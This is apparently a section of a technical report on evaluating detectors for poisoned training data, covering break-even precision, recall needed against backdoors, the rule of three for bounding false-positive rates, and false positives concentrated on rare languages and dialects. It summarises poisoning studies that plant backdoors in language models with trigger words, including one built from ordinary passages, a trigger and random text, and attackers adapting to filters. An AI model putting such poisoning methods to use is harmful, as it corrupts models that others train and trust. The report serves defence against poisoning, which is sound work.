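Some statisticians object to calling AUROC misleading. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that AUROC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases, and that nobody should expect it to reflect how serious different errors are. This is a fair defence of AUROC as a measure of ranking, but a developer setting a threshold still needs the recall and false-positive rate at that threshold.

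The area under the precision-recall curve is a common alternative. It gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring documents, which suits a filter that flags only a tiny share of the corpus. However, McDermott and colleagues show that it is not generally the better measure for rare events, and that choosing models by it can favour groups in which positives are more common. The area also changes with the prevalence in the test set, so a value from a balanced set doesn't apply to a corpus at 1 ppm.

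### Convert a published precision to another prevalence

A published precision is still useful if the paper also gives the share of positives in its test set. The reader can divide the odds that a flag was right by the odds of a positive in the test set to get the likelihood ratio, and apply that ratio to another prevalence.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 11 teams in a medical competition to look for early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set had 3,232 images with signs of cancer or its precursors and 23,176 without. The winning program had an AUROC of 0.920, and its precision was 32% at the threshold that caught 90% of the positive images.

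The odds that a flag was right were 32 to 68, or 0.47, and the odds that a test image was positive were 0.14. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The organisers considered 100 negative images for each positive one realistic, and at that ratio the expected precision is about 3.3%. When they resampled the test set to match, they measured 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. If one document in a million were poisoned, a detector with the same likelihood ratio would be right about once in 300,000 flags.

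Developers who run their own tests can calculate precision from their results and the expected prevalence of poisoned documents. Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring recall and the false-positive rate on the full test set, then putting both into the formula with the expected prevalence. They advise against discarding test examples to imitate the real prevalence, because a smaller test set gives noisier estimates. The result applies to a training corpus only if the poisoned and legitimate documents in the test set resemble those in the corpus.

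## Decide how much recall and precision are enough

A detector that wrongly flags 10,000 documents for each poison it finds can still be useful if the developer deletes flagged documents without reviewing them. Its low precision then matters only if losing the wrongly flagged documents does more harm than removing the poisons prevents.

### When deleting flagged documents pays

B is the value to the developer of removing a poisoned document, and c is the harm from losing a legitimate one, in the same units. P is the detector's precision.

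1. A flagged document is a poison with probability P, so deleting it gains PB on average.
2. It is legitimate with probability 1 − P, so deleting it costs (1 − P)c on average.
3. Deletion pays when PB is greater than (1 − P)c, which rearranges to:

P > c ÷ (B + c)

In terms of documents, deletion pays if the filter loses fewer than B/c legitimate documents for each poison it removes.

If B is 10,000c, the break-even precision is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. The running example's 1% detector has almost exactly that precision. Deleting its 990 true positives gains 9.9 million c and deleting its false positives loses 10 million c, so the losses exceed the gains by about 1%.

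Few developers could say what B is for a single poisoned document, so it is easier to ask how much of the corpus they would give up to remove all the poisons. At B = 10,000c, the 1,000 poisons do as much harm as losing 10 million legitimate documents, or 1% of the corpus. The next table shows other values for the running example.

| Value of removing one poison (B) | Share of the corpus worth giving up to remove all 1,000 | Break-even precision | Highest false-positive rate at 99% recall |
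|---|---|---|---|
| 100c | 0.01% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000c | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000c | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100,000c | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |

A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for a developer in the first two rows, but lower than a developer in the last row needs. If B were above about a million times c, the rule would favour deleting the whole corpus. That is absurd, so c can't stay constant when losses are very large.

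The estimate of prevalence matters just as much. With only 250 poisons in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's final mix, the same detector discards about 156,000 legitimate documents per poison, so B must exceed 156,000c. If there is only a 10% chance of any attack, the expected gain falls to a tenth, but the developer loses the legitimate documents either way. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to defences that repair a finished model. Published estimates of the harm these defences do are usually based on the assumption that the model is poisoned. In the paper's main test on image classifiers, seven of eight defences also lowered the accuracy of practically clean models, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined them.

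A filter can pass the break-even test and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose a detector catches 900 poisons and flags 1 million legitimate documents, and lowering its threshold raises those numbers to 990 and 10 million. If B is 20,000c, deletion is worthwhile at both thresholds, but the net gain falls from 17 million c to 9.8 million c. The lower threshold removes 100,000 more legitimate documents for each extra poison it catches, well above the break-even point of 20,000. The developer should therefore apply the test to the extra documents that a lower threshold would flag, as well as to the whole filter.

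### How much a lost document costs

There are good reasons to think that c is small, though the amount of data already discarded in curation may make it look smaller than it is. The Olmo 3 team kept less than 4% of the documents it started with, so losing another 1% looks minor. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with comment sections through similar filters, the quality filter alone removed more than half of the pages that reached it. But curation mostly removes duplicates and text that a classifier rates as poor. If a poison detector runs after curation, its false positives are documents that the developer chose to keep, which are probably worth more.

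Training models on filtered data is a more direct test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, from pretraining data. The resulting models were generally as capable as others but did poorly on tests related to biological threats. Filtering can evidently keep a model from learning a subject without visibly affecting its average performance. That was the aim of the study, but a poison detector whose false positives cluster in one subject could do the same by accident.

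Researchers who filter retrieval databases, the collections that a model looks things up in, argue that a system can do without a document if others contain the same knowledge. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CleanBase* for a detector that links documents with unusually similar meanings. The detector flags every group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another, because attackers often write several similar texts about one question.

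The detector wrongly flagged an average of about 1.9% of legitimate documents across six databases. In one database of 5.2 million documents, it wrongly flagged 4%, or roughly 209,000. Yet when everything it flagged was deleted, the share of ordinary test questions for which the system retrieved at least one relevant document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%.

Jin and colleagues point out that those questions may not have depended on the deleted documents. They therefore sampled documents that their detector or either of two others had wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question about each. Without a filter, the system found the source document for 93.8% of these questions. That fell to 85.0% after filtering with CleanBase and to 10.3% after filtering with PromptGuard, which wrongly flagged 27.9% of legitimate documents on average. Most of the sampled documents probably came from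 PromptGuard's false positives, so the drop to 85.0% probably understates the loss for questions about documents that CleanBase removes.

Answer quality fell less than retrieval quality did. The answers' average similarity to reference answers, on a scale where 100 means identical, fell from 83.4 to 82.8 with CleanBase and to 73.8 with PromptGuard. Other documents, or the model's own knowledge, seem to have supplied much of the missing information. But CleanBase deletes every document in a group it flags, so if the only three pages about a village resemble one another, it may remove all three, leaving no other page to draw on.

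In the break-even rule, c is an average over the wrongly flagged documents, so a few irreplaceable ones can raise it sharply. If one in a hundred is unique, and losing it does 1,000 times as much harm as losing an ordinary one, c is about 11 times as high as it would be if all were ordinary, and a break-even precision of 0.01% becomes 0.11%. The average also depends on how the false positives are distributed, since losing 1% of all documents can mean losing a much larger share of one language or format.

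### When removing some of the poisons achieves nothing

The rule also assumes that every poisoned document removed is equally valuable. This is wrong for a backdoor that needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, because removing some prevents the attack only if fewer than that minimum remain.

Let N be the number of poisons planted for one backdoor and k the smallest number with which it works. A filter with recall r leaves (1 − r)N surviving poisons on average. For this to be less than k, recall must satisfy:

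r > 1 − k ÷ N

Suppose k is 100, the number of poisons that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, where 250 worked. An attacker with 250 poisons then fails on average if recall is above 60%. Against 1,000 poisons, recall must be above 90%, and against 10,000, above 99%.

These figures don't allow for random variation. If the detector catches each poison independently with probability r, the number of survivors follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(N × r × (1 − r)). At N = 250 and 60% recall, an average of 100 poisons survive, with a standard deviation of about 8, so fewer than 100 survive slightly less than half the time. At a recall of two thirds, the average falls to 83 and the chance of fewer than 100 survivors rises to about 98%.

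| Poisons planted (N) | Recall that leaves 100 on average | Recall for a 99% chance of fewer than 100 | Recall that leaves 50 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | about 67% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% | about 92% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99% | about 99.2% | 99.5% |

The required recall depends on how the poisons are divided among attackers. If a single attacker planted the 1,000 poisons in the running example, the filter needs about 92% recall. If four attackers each planted 250 of them for a different backdoor, about 70% is enough to stop all four with near certainty.

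This can change which of two detectors is better. In the running example, the previous section's detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million has a precision of about 44%, but it misses about 200 poisons. If those all belong to one backdoor that needs only 100, the backdoor still works. The crude detector, with 99% recall and a precision of 0.0099%, misses only about ten, which is too few for the attack to succeed. It is worth using if the developer would give up 1% of the corpus to prevent that backdoor.

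### Why 100 surviving poisons may be too many

For the gibberish backdoor, the minimum number of poisoned documents is somewhere between 100 and 250. Other attacks have worked with fewer, at least in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) taught models to answer "Sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger word. The attack began to work at around 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.

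The minimum number of poisoned examples needed can be lower still, and it can change with the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's effect was barely detectable with 15 poisoned examples, but it worked about half the time with 19 and more than 90% of the time with 23. Removing eight of the 23 would have left 15 and nearly stopped the backdoor. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 15 examples were enough to make the backdoor reliable, so removing eight would have achieved little.

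Near the minimum number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor, chance also affects whether the attack works. In the *SilentCall* experiments, four training runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. A developer who tests a filter with one training run could see the backdoor fail and wrongly conclude that the filter had removed enough poison.

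Some backdoors instead weaken gradually as the number of poisons falls. Hu and colleagues tested a command-running backdoor with a rare trigger string in a model with 4 billion parameters. With about 500,000 poisons, it worked on 20.0% of prompts. With about 50,000, it worked on only 0.8%, no better than with 2,500. A filter with 90% recall could therefore have prevented most of the successes in that setting. Hu and colleagues still argue that filters need "near-perfect recall" because so few poisons are enough for an attack, and even a 0.8% success rate is serious when success means running an attacker's command.

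Recall alone doesn't show how well an attack will still work after filtering. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of filters for collections that include images and text, found that filters with similar recall can leave models with different attack success rates after training. A developer can estimate the remaining risk by planting known poisons in a smaller corpus, filtering it, training several models on the result and measuring how often the attack succeeds, but the estimate applies only to attacks like the one tested.

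### Similar poisons escape together

The binomial calculation assumes that the detector catches or misses each poison independently. Attackers, however, often produce poisons from one recipe. Souly and colleagues, for example, made all their gibberish poisons by combining an ordinary passage, the trigger and random text. A detector will probably recognise most documents made from the same recipe or miss most of them.

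A filter's recall depends on the attack, which sometimes helps the developer. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes undisguised poisons, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality. But when Jin and colleagues tested PromptGuard on one database against nine attacks, it missed at most 1% of the poisoned documents from six of them, 70% from another and more than 99% from the remaining two. Its average recall across the nine is about 70%, but that average is a poor guide to its recall against any particular attacker.

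If 250 poisons come in ten batches of 25, and the detector catches or misses each batch as a whole, a recall of two thirds gives a 56% chance that fewer than 100 poisons survive. The chance would be 98% if the detector caught or missed each poison independently. A 99% chance takes a recall of about 91% with batches, compared with about 67% with independent poisons. If the detector catches or misses all 250 together, the chance of stopping the attack is two thirds. Recall averaged over many kinds of poison is then the probability that the filter stops an attack, not the share of an attacker's poisons that it removes.

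Attackers can also adapt to the filter. When Jin and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how both CleanBase and the retrieval system worked, the share of poisoned documents that the filter missed rose from 34% to 96% for one attack. The altered documents were less effective even without a filter, but recall measured on older attacks would have been far too high.

### What higher recall costs in legitimate documents

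Raising recall with the same detector means lowering its threshold, and the number of extra false positives depends on how much the scores of poisoned and legitimate documents overlap. The table illustrates this with a detector whose scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It covers the recalls needed for a 99% chance that fewer than 100 poisoned documents survive, if the detector catches them independently.

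| Poisons planted for one backdoor | Recall needed | Legitimate documents flagged per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 67% | about 13,000 |
| 1,000 | about 92% | about 580,000 |
| 10,000 | about 99.2% | about 12 million |

Against 250 poisons, a developer with this detector can use a strict threshold and lose very little of the corpus. Against 1,000, the loss is about 45 times as large, but still only 0.06% of the corpus. Against 10,000, it is about 1.2%. These figures assume that the detector's scores follow bell curves. Real scores may not, particularly at the extremes, which the smallest figures depend on.

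No fixed recall is enough against every attacker, because an attacker can make up for a filter by planting more documents. But the filter increases how many they have to plant. If 100 surviving poisoned documents are enough for the attack, an attacker facing a filter with 99% recall has to get about 10,000 into the corpus before the filter runs. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, this would take about 7.5 million attempts, compared with 75,000 without the poison filter.

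The bell-curve detector is also much better than some that researchers have tested. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a defence that removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, using a fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing half of the data eliminated only 48% of the poisons, slightly less than the 50% expected from random deletion. If that pattern held at other thresholds, 90% recall would mean deleting roughly 90% of the legitimate data.

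## Measure a false-positive rate of one in a million

The error rates in the calculations above are mostly assumptions. A developer has to measure a real detector's rates on test documents, and measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a very large test. In the running example, 50% precision requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million. A detector that flags nothing in a test of 10,000 legitimate documents might meet that target, but its true rate could be 300 times the target.

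### The rule of three

To derive the factor of 300, let f be the detector's true false-positive rate and n the number of legitimate documents in the test.

1. The detector lets one legitimate document through with probability 1 − f.
2. If its errors are independent, it lets all n through with probability (1 − f)^n, which is very close to e^(−fn) when f is small.
3. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a test without false alarms is the one that makes this probability 5%.
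4. Solving e^(−fn) = 0.05 gives fn = 2.996, so f is about 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no false alarms in the test would be less than 5%.

To bound the false-positive rate at one in a million, a developer must test 3 million legitimate documents and get no false alarms. The running example needs a rate of one in a hundred million for 99% precision, which takes a test of 300 million documents, nearly a third of the corpus. If a single attacker plants 250 poisoned documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's final mix, 50% precision takes a test of about 47 million legitimate documents.

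Each false alarm makes the necessary test larger:

| False alarms in the test | Legitimate documents needed to bound the rate at one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

A detector needs a false-positive rate far below the target to pass reliably. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of processing 3 million documents without a false alarm. If its true rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

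The same arithmetic limits how strict a threshold the developer can justify. With 10,000 legitimate documents, the strictest is the highest score among them, and on average about one in 10,000 new legitimate documents will score higher. A stricter threshold relies on a guess about how the scores are distributed, like the bell curves in the previous section.

Web pages may not be independent test cases, because pages from one site often share a template. Suppose the 3 million test documents come from 30,000 sites with 100 pages each, and the detector flags either all of a site's pages or none. The test then contains only 30,000 independent trials, and finding no false alarms bounds the false-positive rate at one in 10,000. A developer should sample from as many sites as possible and count the sites that produce false alarms.

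### Finding legitimate documents to test on

A developer with a billion documents can spare 3 million for a test, but can't be sure that they are all legitimate. If one document in a million is poisoned, a random sample of 3 million contains three poisoned documents on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A perfect detector would flag them all, and would fail the test 95% of the time if the developer counted every flag as a false alarm.

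People can check the flagged documents by hand, since a detector close to the target rate would flag only a few. But a reviewer may not recognise a well-written poisoned document, and would then record a correct flag as a false positive. This error makes the measured false-positive rate higher than the true one, which is the safer direction.

Another option is to test on text from before the problem existed. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for detectors of AI-generated text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran the detectors on 30 Common Crawl releases from before 2022, when very little such text was online, and treated the flags as false positives. This avoids labelling millions of pages and tests the detector on the same kind of crawl it will later be used on.

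Older crawls are probably less poisoned, but they also contain very little AI-generated or AI-edited text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of crawled pages with enough text to analyse contained such text. If a poison detector were tested only on older crawls, its false-positive rate on these pages would be unknown.

### What published detectors achieve

Published tests of poison detectors are far smaller than these sizes, and most of the measured false-positive rates are too high for a larger test to matter. *TraceGuard* describes a filter for collections of images paired with text. The filter ranks examples by how oddly their images and texts relate to the rest of the collection, then removes a group that stands out in several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. At those rates, a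 filter would flag 54 million legitimate documents in the running example, or about 55,000 for each poison it caught.

The false-positive rate varied widely around the average, from no measured false positives in three set-ups to 16.2% in another. The filter also removed 5–10% of the examples in collections that contained no poison, and 20% of those in a clean collection that mixed several sources. This is partly a result of its design. If the filter finds no clear dividing line in the rankings, it starts from the top-ranked 1% of examples and removes them unless it finds a more distinctive group. In a corpus of a billion documents, 1% would be 10 million.

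The poisons in these tests were also far more common than 1 ppm. With one attack, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four non-zero poisoning rates tested below 5%, and 5% is 50,000 times the rate in the running example. Good recall at the higher rates is therefore weak evidence that the method would find rare poisons.

Detectors for text alone did worse in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026). Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 ordinary examples of mathematics questions and answers. The poisons were meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people had contributed to its training data. They tried three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of a collection, and ran each on the questions, the answers and both together. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. A language model that judged the quality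 of each example found about 4% of the poisons, with a precision of 1.7%, slightly below the share of poisons in the mixture.

The best combination had a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 1.3%. Its likelihood ratio is then about 30, so at 1 ppm about one flag in 34,000 would be correct. The anomaly detectors also had an advantage, because the researchers set them to flag 2% of the examples, matching the known share of poisons, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even if a detector had flagged none of the 5,040 ordinary examples, the test could only have shown that its false-positive rate was below about one in 1,700.

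Research on machine-written text offers a more careful way to report false positives. Cui, Meng and Tang (*NormDetect*, 2026) designed a detector for websites that want to find posts written by language models without accusing human writers. They set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and checked it on 7,521 other human-written documents from eight kinds of source, including news, recipes and reviews. For each kind, they calculated a 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate, using an exact method that gives almost the same answer as the rule of three when there are no false positives. A detector passed only if the bound was 1% or lower for every kind and for all the documents together.

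NormDetect flagged eight human documents and passed, with a highest bound of 0.91%. Ten of the 17 other detectors failed in the main comparison, although they had been set for the same overall rate. One of them, RADAR, wrongly flagged only two of the 7,521 documents. Its reported bound of 1.20% implies that both were reviews. The test had only 521 reviews, and two false alarms among them are too many to rule out a rate above 1%. RADAR may have failed more because there were so few reviews than because of any fault in the detector.

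Reporting a bound for each kind of document reveals such gaps, but bounding the rate at one in a million for each of eight kinds takes at least 24 million legitimate documents. NormDetect's recall was 55.5% at a much looser threshold, and a stricter one could only lower it.

### Rates measured on benchmarks don't carry over

A large test still gives the wrong false-positive rate if its documents differ from those in the corpus. For example, Visokay and colleagues' main detector was an open model from Pangram, a company that makes AI-text detectors. They set its threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in standard test collections. On their control crawls, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language.

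The flagged pages could have been early machine-written text, so the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages, including 1,593 that the open model had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged only two pages, neither of them among the 1,593, so the open model's flags were almost certainly false positives. They also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the open model was reacting to page templates.

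Pangram 4's result is among the best here, but two flags in 20,100 pages can only bound its false-positive rate at about one in 3,200. That bound is over 300 times the target for a poison detector, and Pangram 4 is designed to detect something much more common than poison.

Nobody knows whether a poison detector's false-positive rate would rise by similar factors from a benchmark to a crawl. If it did, a detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million on the benchmark would have a precision of about 18% on English-only pages and 3% on bilingual ones, instead of the expected 50%. The safest test set is therefore a random sample of the corpus, taken at the point in the pipeline where the filter will run.

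### The closest precedent: rare languages in a web crawl

Caswell and colleagues at Google Research met the same problem when they tried to collect web text in a thousand languages. They needed a program that could recognise the few pages in languages like Oromo or Cherokee among everything else online. Such programs did very well in tests, and many researchers considered the task solved.

Their worked example has 100 billion web pages, of which 10,000 are in the language they want. That prevalence is 0.1 ppm, a tenth of the prevalence in the running example. A classifier with 99% recall finds 9,900 of the pages. If its false-positive rate is 0.01%, it also selects 10 million pages in other languages, so only about 0.1% of the resulting collection is in the right language.

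The results on the real crawl were also poor. The team trained a model on 224 languages, with equal amounts of text for each, and its median F1 on held-out test sets was 96.8%. They ran it on about 100 billion documents, removed duplicates and kept only sentences whose predicted language matched the one predicted for the whole document. Speakers of the languages, or of closely related ones, then read samples of the results. Median precision for the 17 languages checked was 5.5%.

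Rarity accounts for part of the fall, but the web also contained text that the clean test sets didn't. Half of the sentences in the Oromo collection were English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letters "essa" are common in Oromo. The Varhadi collection was mostly garbled text from PDF files. No other language uses the Cherokee script, so a classifier can get a perfect score on a test set. But people online decorate English words with Cherokee letters, and only 16% of the Cherokee collection was in Cherokee.

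In a corpus this large, a rare quirk can cause most of the flags. If one page in 100,000 triggers a detector by accident, a test of 10,000 pages will probably contain no such pages, while a crawl of 100 billion will contain about a million.

The team tried several repairs on the collected text:

- Keeping only sentences in which at least 20% of the words appeared on a list of known words for the language raised median precision to 52.5%.
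- Keeping only sentences with at least one word that is common in the language but rare on the rest of the internet raised it to 47.5%.
- Filtering with a larger neural network, which had also learned from the noisy crawl text, raised it to 71.2%.

The best repair varied by language. For Oromo, the distinctive words gave a precision of 80%, compared with 33% for the neural network. For Swiss German, which is easily confused with standard German, the best precision was 16%, and nothing worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole. The repairs kept most of the sentences in the target language in the clean test sets, but nobody measured how many they lost in web text.

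Going from 5.5% to 71.2% multiplies the odds that a sentence is in the right language by about 42. The same increase in odds would help much less with poisons, raising the precision of the running example's 1% detector from 0.0099% to only about 0.4%.

Language identification is also easier to check than poison detection. A fluent speaker can tell whether a sentence is in Oromo, but a poisoned page may look like any other page. Attackers may try to make poison that evades a detector, whereas nobody was writing fake Oromo to fool the language classifier. Caswell and colleagues also advise having people inspect samples of what a system collects from the web, which applies directly to poison detectors.

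Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) revisited the ten million false positives in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* and concluded that the problem remains. They argue that better metrics and later filtering reduce the damage but don't remove its cause, because the classifier still treats every language as a candidate in every context.

They propose using context to set the starting probability. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and is almost absent from the web as a whole, but it is common in online groups devoted to reviving it. If a classifier's input includes the fact that a post comes from such a group, it can start with a much higher probability that the post is in Louisiana Creole. But public test sets usually leave out where a text came from, and many current classifiers can't easily use that information.

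The same idea could help with poisons if some sources are riskier than others. Suppose 1% of the running example's corpus contains 900 of its 1,000 poisons. Poison prevalence in that part is 90 ppm, so a detector run only on it, with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, would have a precision of about 47%. Measuring that false-positive rate takes tens of thousands of documents instead of millions. But the developer would have to know where the poisons are likely to be, the detector would miss the 100 poisons elsewhere, and attackers could move to sources it doesn't cover.

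### Why the number of flags doesn't reveal the prevalence

Since a detector's error rates link the number of poisons to the number of flags, it may seem possible to work backwards and estimate prevalence. In the symbols of the precision formula, the share of documents that the detector flags is:

observed flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the prevalence correction:

π = (observed flag rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

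The correction works reasonably well for something common. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI-generated text, and a detector has 72.5% recall and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. It flags 20.8% of pages, and the correction recovers the true 24%. A researcher who wrongly believed the false-positive rate was 1% would get 27.7%, which is too high but still informative.

The running example's 1% detector would flag about 10,000,000 documents in a corpus with no poisons, and only 980 more in the poisoned one. The number of false positives varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3,100, so even a developer who knew both error rates exactly couldn't tell from the number of flagged documents whether the corpus was poisoned.

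The developer doesn't know the detector's error rates exactly, and the uncertainty in the false-positive rate, f, matters most. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 1 ppm, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 40 billion legitimate documents, or about 40 times the whole corpus. A benchmark that doesn't match the corpus causes a much larger error. If the detector's false-positive rate is 1% on the benchmark but 4.5% on the corpus, the corrected estimate for a clean corpus would be 3.6% poisoned, or 36 million documents.

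Visokay and colleagues used a more sophisticated version of this correction. Their statistical model estimates prevalence and the error rates together, allows the rates to differ between kinds of pages, and carries the uncertainty through to the final figures. Its estimates for 2019, when there was hardly any AI-generated text, still ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how well connected the websites were. Errors of that size are too small to cast doubt on the rise to 24%, but they equal 8,000 to 49,000 ppm.

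The correction becomes useful once f is no larger than π. A detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million flags about 1,990 documents in the running example. A developer who knows only that the false-positive rate is between zero and one in a million can infer that the corpus contains roughly 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned documents. People could also read all of the flagged documents.

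## Find out which legitimate documents are wrongly flagged

Two detectors with the same false-positive rate can do very different amounts of harm. One may flag legitimate documents almost at random, while the other flags a third of everything written in a few small languages. A developer therefore needs the false-positive rate within each group of documents as well as the overall rate.

### How an overall rate hides a concentrated loss

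The overall false-positive rate is the sum of the group false-positive rates, each weighted by the group's size. If w is a group's share of the legitimate documents and f is its false-positive rate, then for groups 1 to n:

overall rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₙfₙ

Suppose the running example's corpus has 20,000 documents in one language and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them, so 6,000 legitimate documents are lost. That language makes up only 20 in every million documents in the corpus, so these errors add 0.00002 × 0.3, or 6 per million, to the overall false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, or 10,000 per million, the addition is too small to show after rounding.

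No term can be larger than the sum, so a group's false positive rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of the corpus. This limit is only useful for large groups. At an overall rate of 1%, a detector could flag every document in a group that makes up less than 1% of the corpus. At a rate of one in a million, it flags 1,000 legitimate documents in the running example. Those could be at most 5% of the language with 20,000 documents, but they could include every document in a language with 1,000 or fewer.

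Many languages are that small. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 5 billion web documents in languages other than English. Only 474 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script have more than 1,000 documents. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about 5,000 documents in this corpus, enough to remove every document in several languages.

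At least one poison detector has shown losses this uneven, though between sources rather than languages. The 20% that *TraceGuard* removed from a clean mixed collection was an average over four sources of equal size. The filter removed 5.7% and 7.1% of two parts of a collection called COCO, 25.8% of CIRR, and 41.4% of CC3M. When the researchers ran it on CC3M alone, it removed only 5.0%. TraceGuard ranks each example against the rest of the collection, so a group's false-positive rate depends on the other data in the collection. A developer using this kind of detector has to measure the group rates on the full mixture.

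### Count flags by group

Each group's false-positive rate is easy to measure because poisoned documents are so rare. Nearly every document that the running example's 1% detector flags is legitimate, so the share of a group's documents that it flags is almost exactly the group's false-positive rate. The developer can run the detector on the corpus and count the flags in each group, without labelling any documents.

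The shortcut fails for a very good detector, because a large share of its flags may be correct. It can also fail in a small group where an attacker has placed many poisoned documents. In both cases, someone has to read flagged documents to find out how many are legitimate.

The developer must also decide which groups to compare. Language, topic, file format and website are obvious choices, but others are easy to overlook, such as the bilingual pages in the previous section, which had a 28.5% false-positive rate. Reading a random sample of flagged documents can reveal groups the developer missed.

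### Why unusual writing gets high scores

Many detectors flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. The model learned these probabilities from its training data, so they are low for anything that was scarce there. This may include poisons, but it also includes rare languages, dialects and specialised notation.

The effect appears even when the meaning stays the same. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared test questions in standard American English with versions in other varieties of English. Perplexity, measured with a model trained on web text, was substantially higher for the other varieties, most of all for Singaporean English.

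In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models matching texts in standard and African American English. In 93% of the pairs, the models were on average less certain of the next token in the African American version. The figure was still 93% when Yang made the models read both versions character by character, so most of the difference probably comes from what the models learned in training rather than from their software splitting unfamiliar spellings into more pieces.

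A moderate difference in average scores can cause a large difference in false positive rates, because a detector's threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. Suppose the scores of ordinary documents follow a bell curve, and the scores of documents in a dialect follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary documents flags about 9% of those in the dialect. A threshold that flags one in a million ordinary documents flags about 87 in a million in the dialect. The stricter threshold flags fewer legitimate documents in both groups, but it increases the ratio between their rates from about 9 to about 87.

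Improbable text may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the deliberately faulty text from Poison Fountain had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for documents in the FineWeb corpus, so a perplexity threshold would tend to flag the real web pages first. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) reports very large false-positive rates for ONION, a method that looks for words that make a text less probable. Models trained on ONION-filtered data performed significantly worse.

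*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) warns that any filter that removes outliers may discard text in minority languages and papers with rare terminology. In its experiments, perplexity filtering improved a model's overall score but left it very weak at problems involving code and other symbols. The model trained on unfiltered data did best on those problems.

Detectors that use other kinds of scores can have the opposite bias. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested a filter for training examples that make a model less safe. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the filter removed English conversations 1.46 times as often as those in other languages. English was also the most frequently removed language in a second collection, although only 6.7% of the examples were in English. Developers can't assume that the rarest languages will lose the most, so they have to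 count the flags for each detector.

### Dialects, languages and people

No published study appears to report a poison detector's false-positive rate by language or dialect. The nearest evidence comes from filters for unsafe, offensive or low-quality text.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that block unsafe requests to image generators. They took 2,400 harmless picture descriptions in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the standard versions, 32.4% of the African American English versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English versions. It flagged Indian English at almost the same rate as standard English, and flagged only 8.0% of the Jamaican English versions.

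The descriptions had the same content, so these differences come from the wording. To check whether the filter was reacting to unfamiliar text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard versions until a language-and-image model rated them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos did not explain the higher rates. Scarcity in the training data is therefore only part of the cause. A filter can also learn to associate particular features of a dialect with unsafe content.

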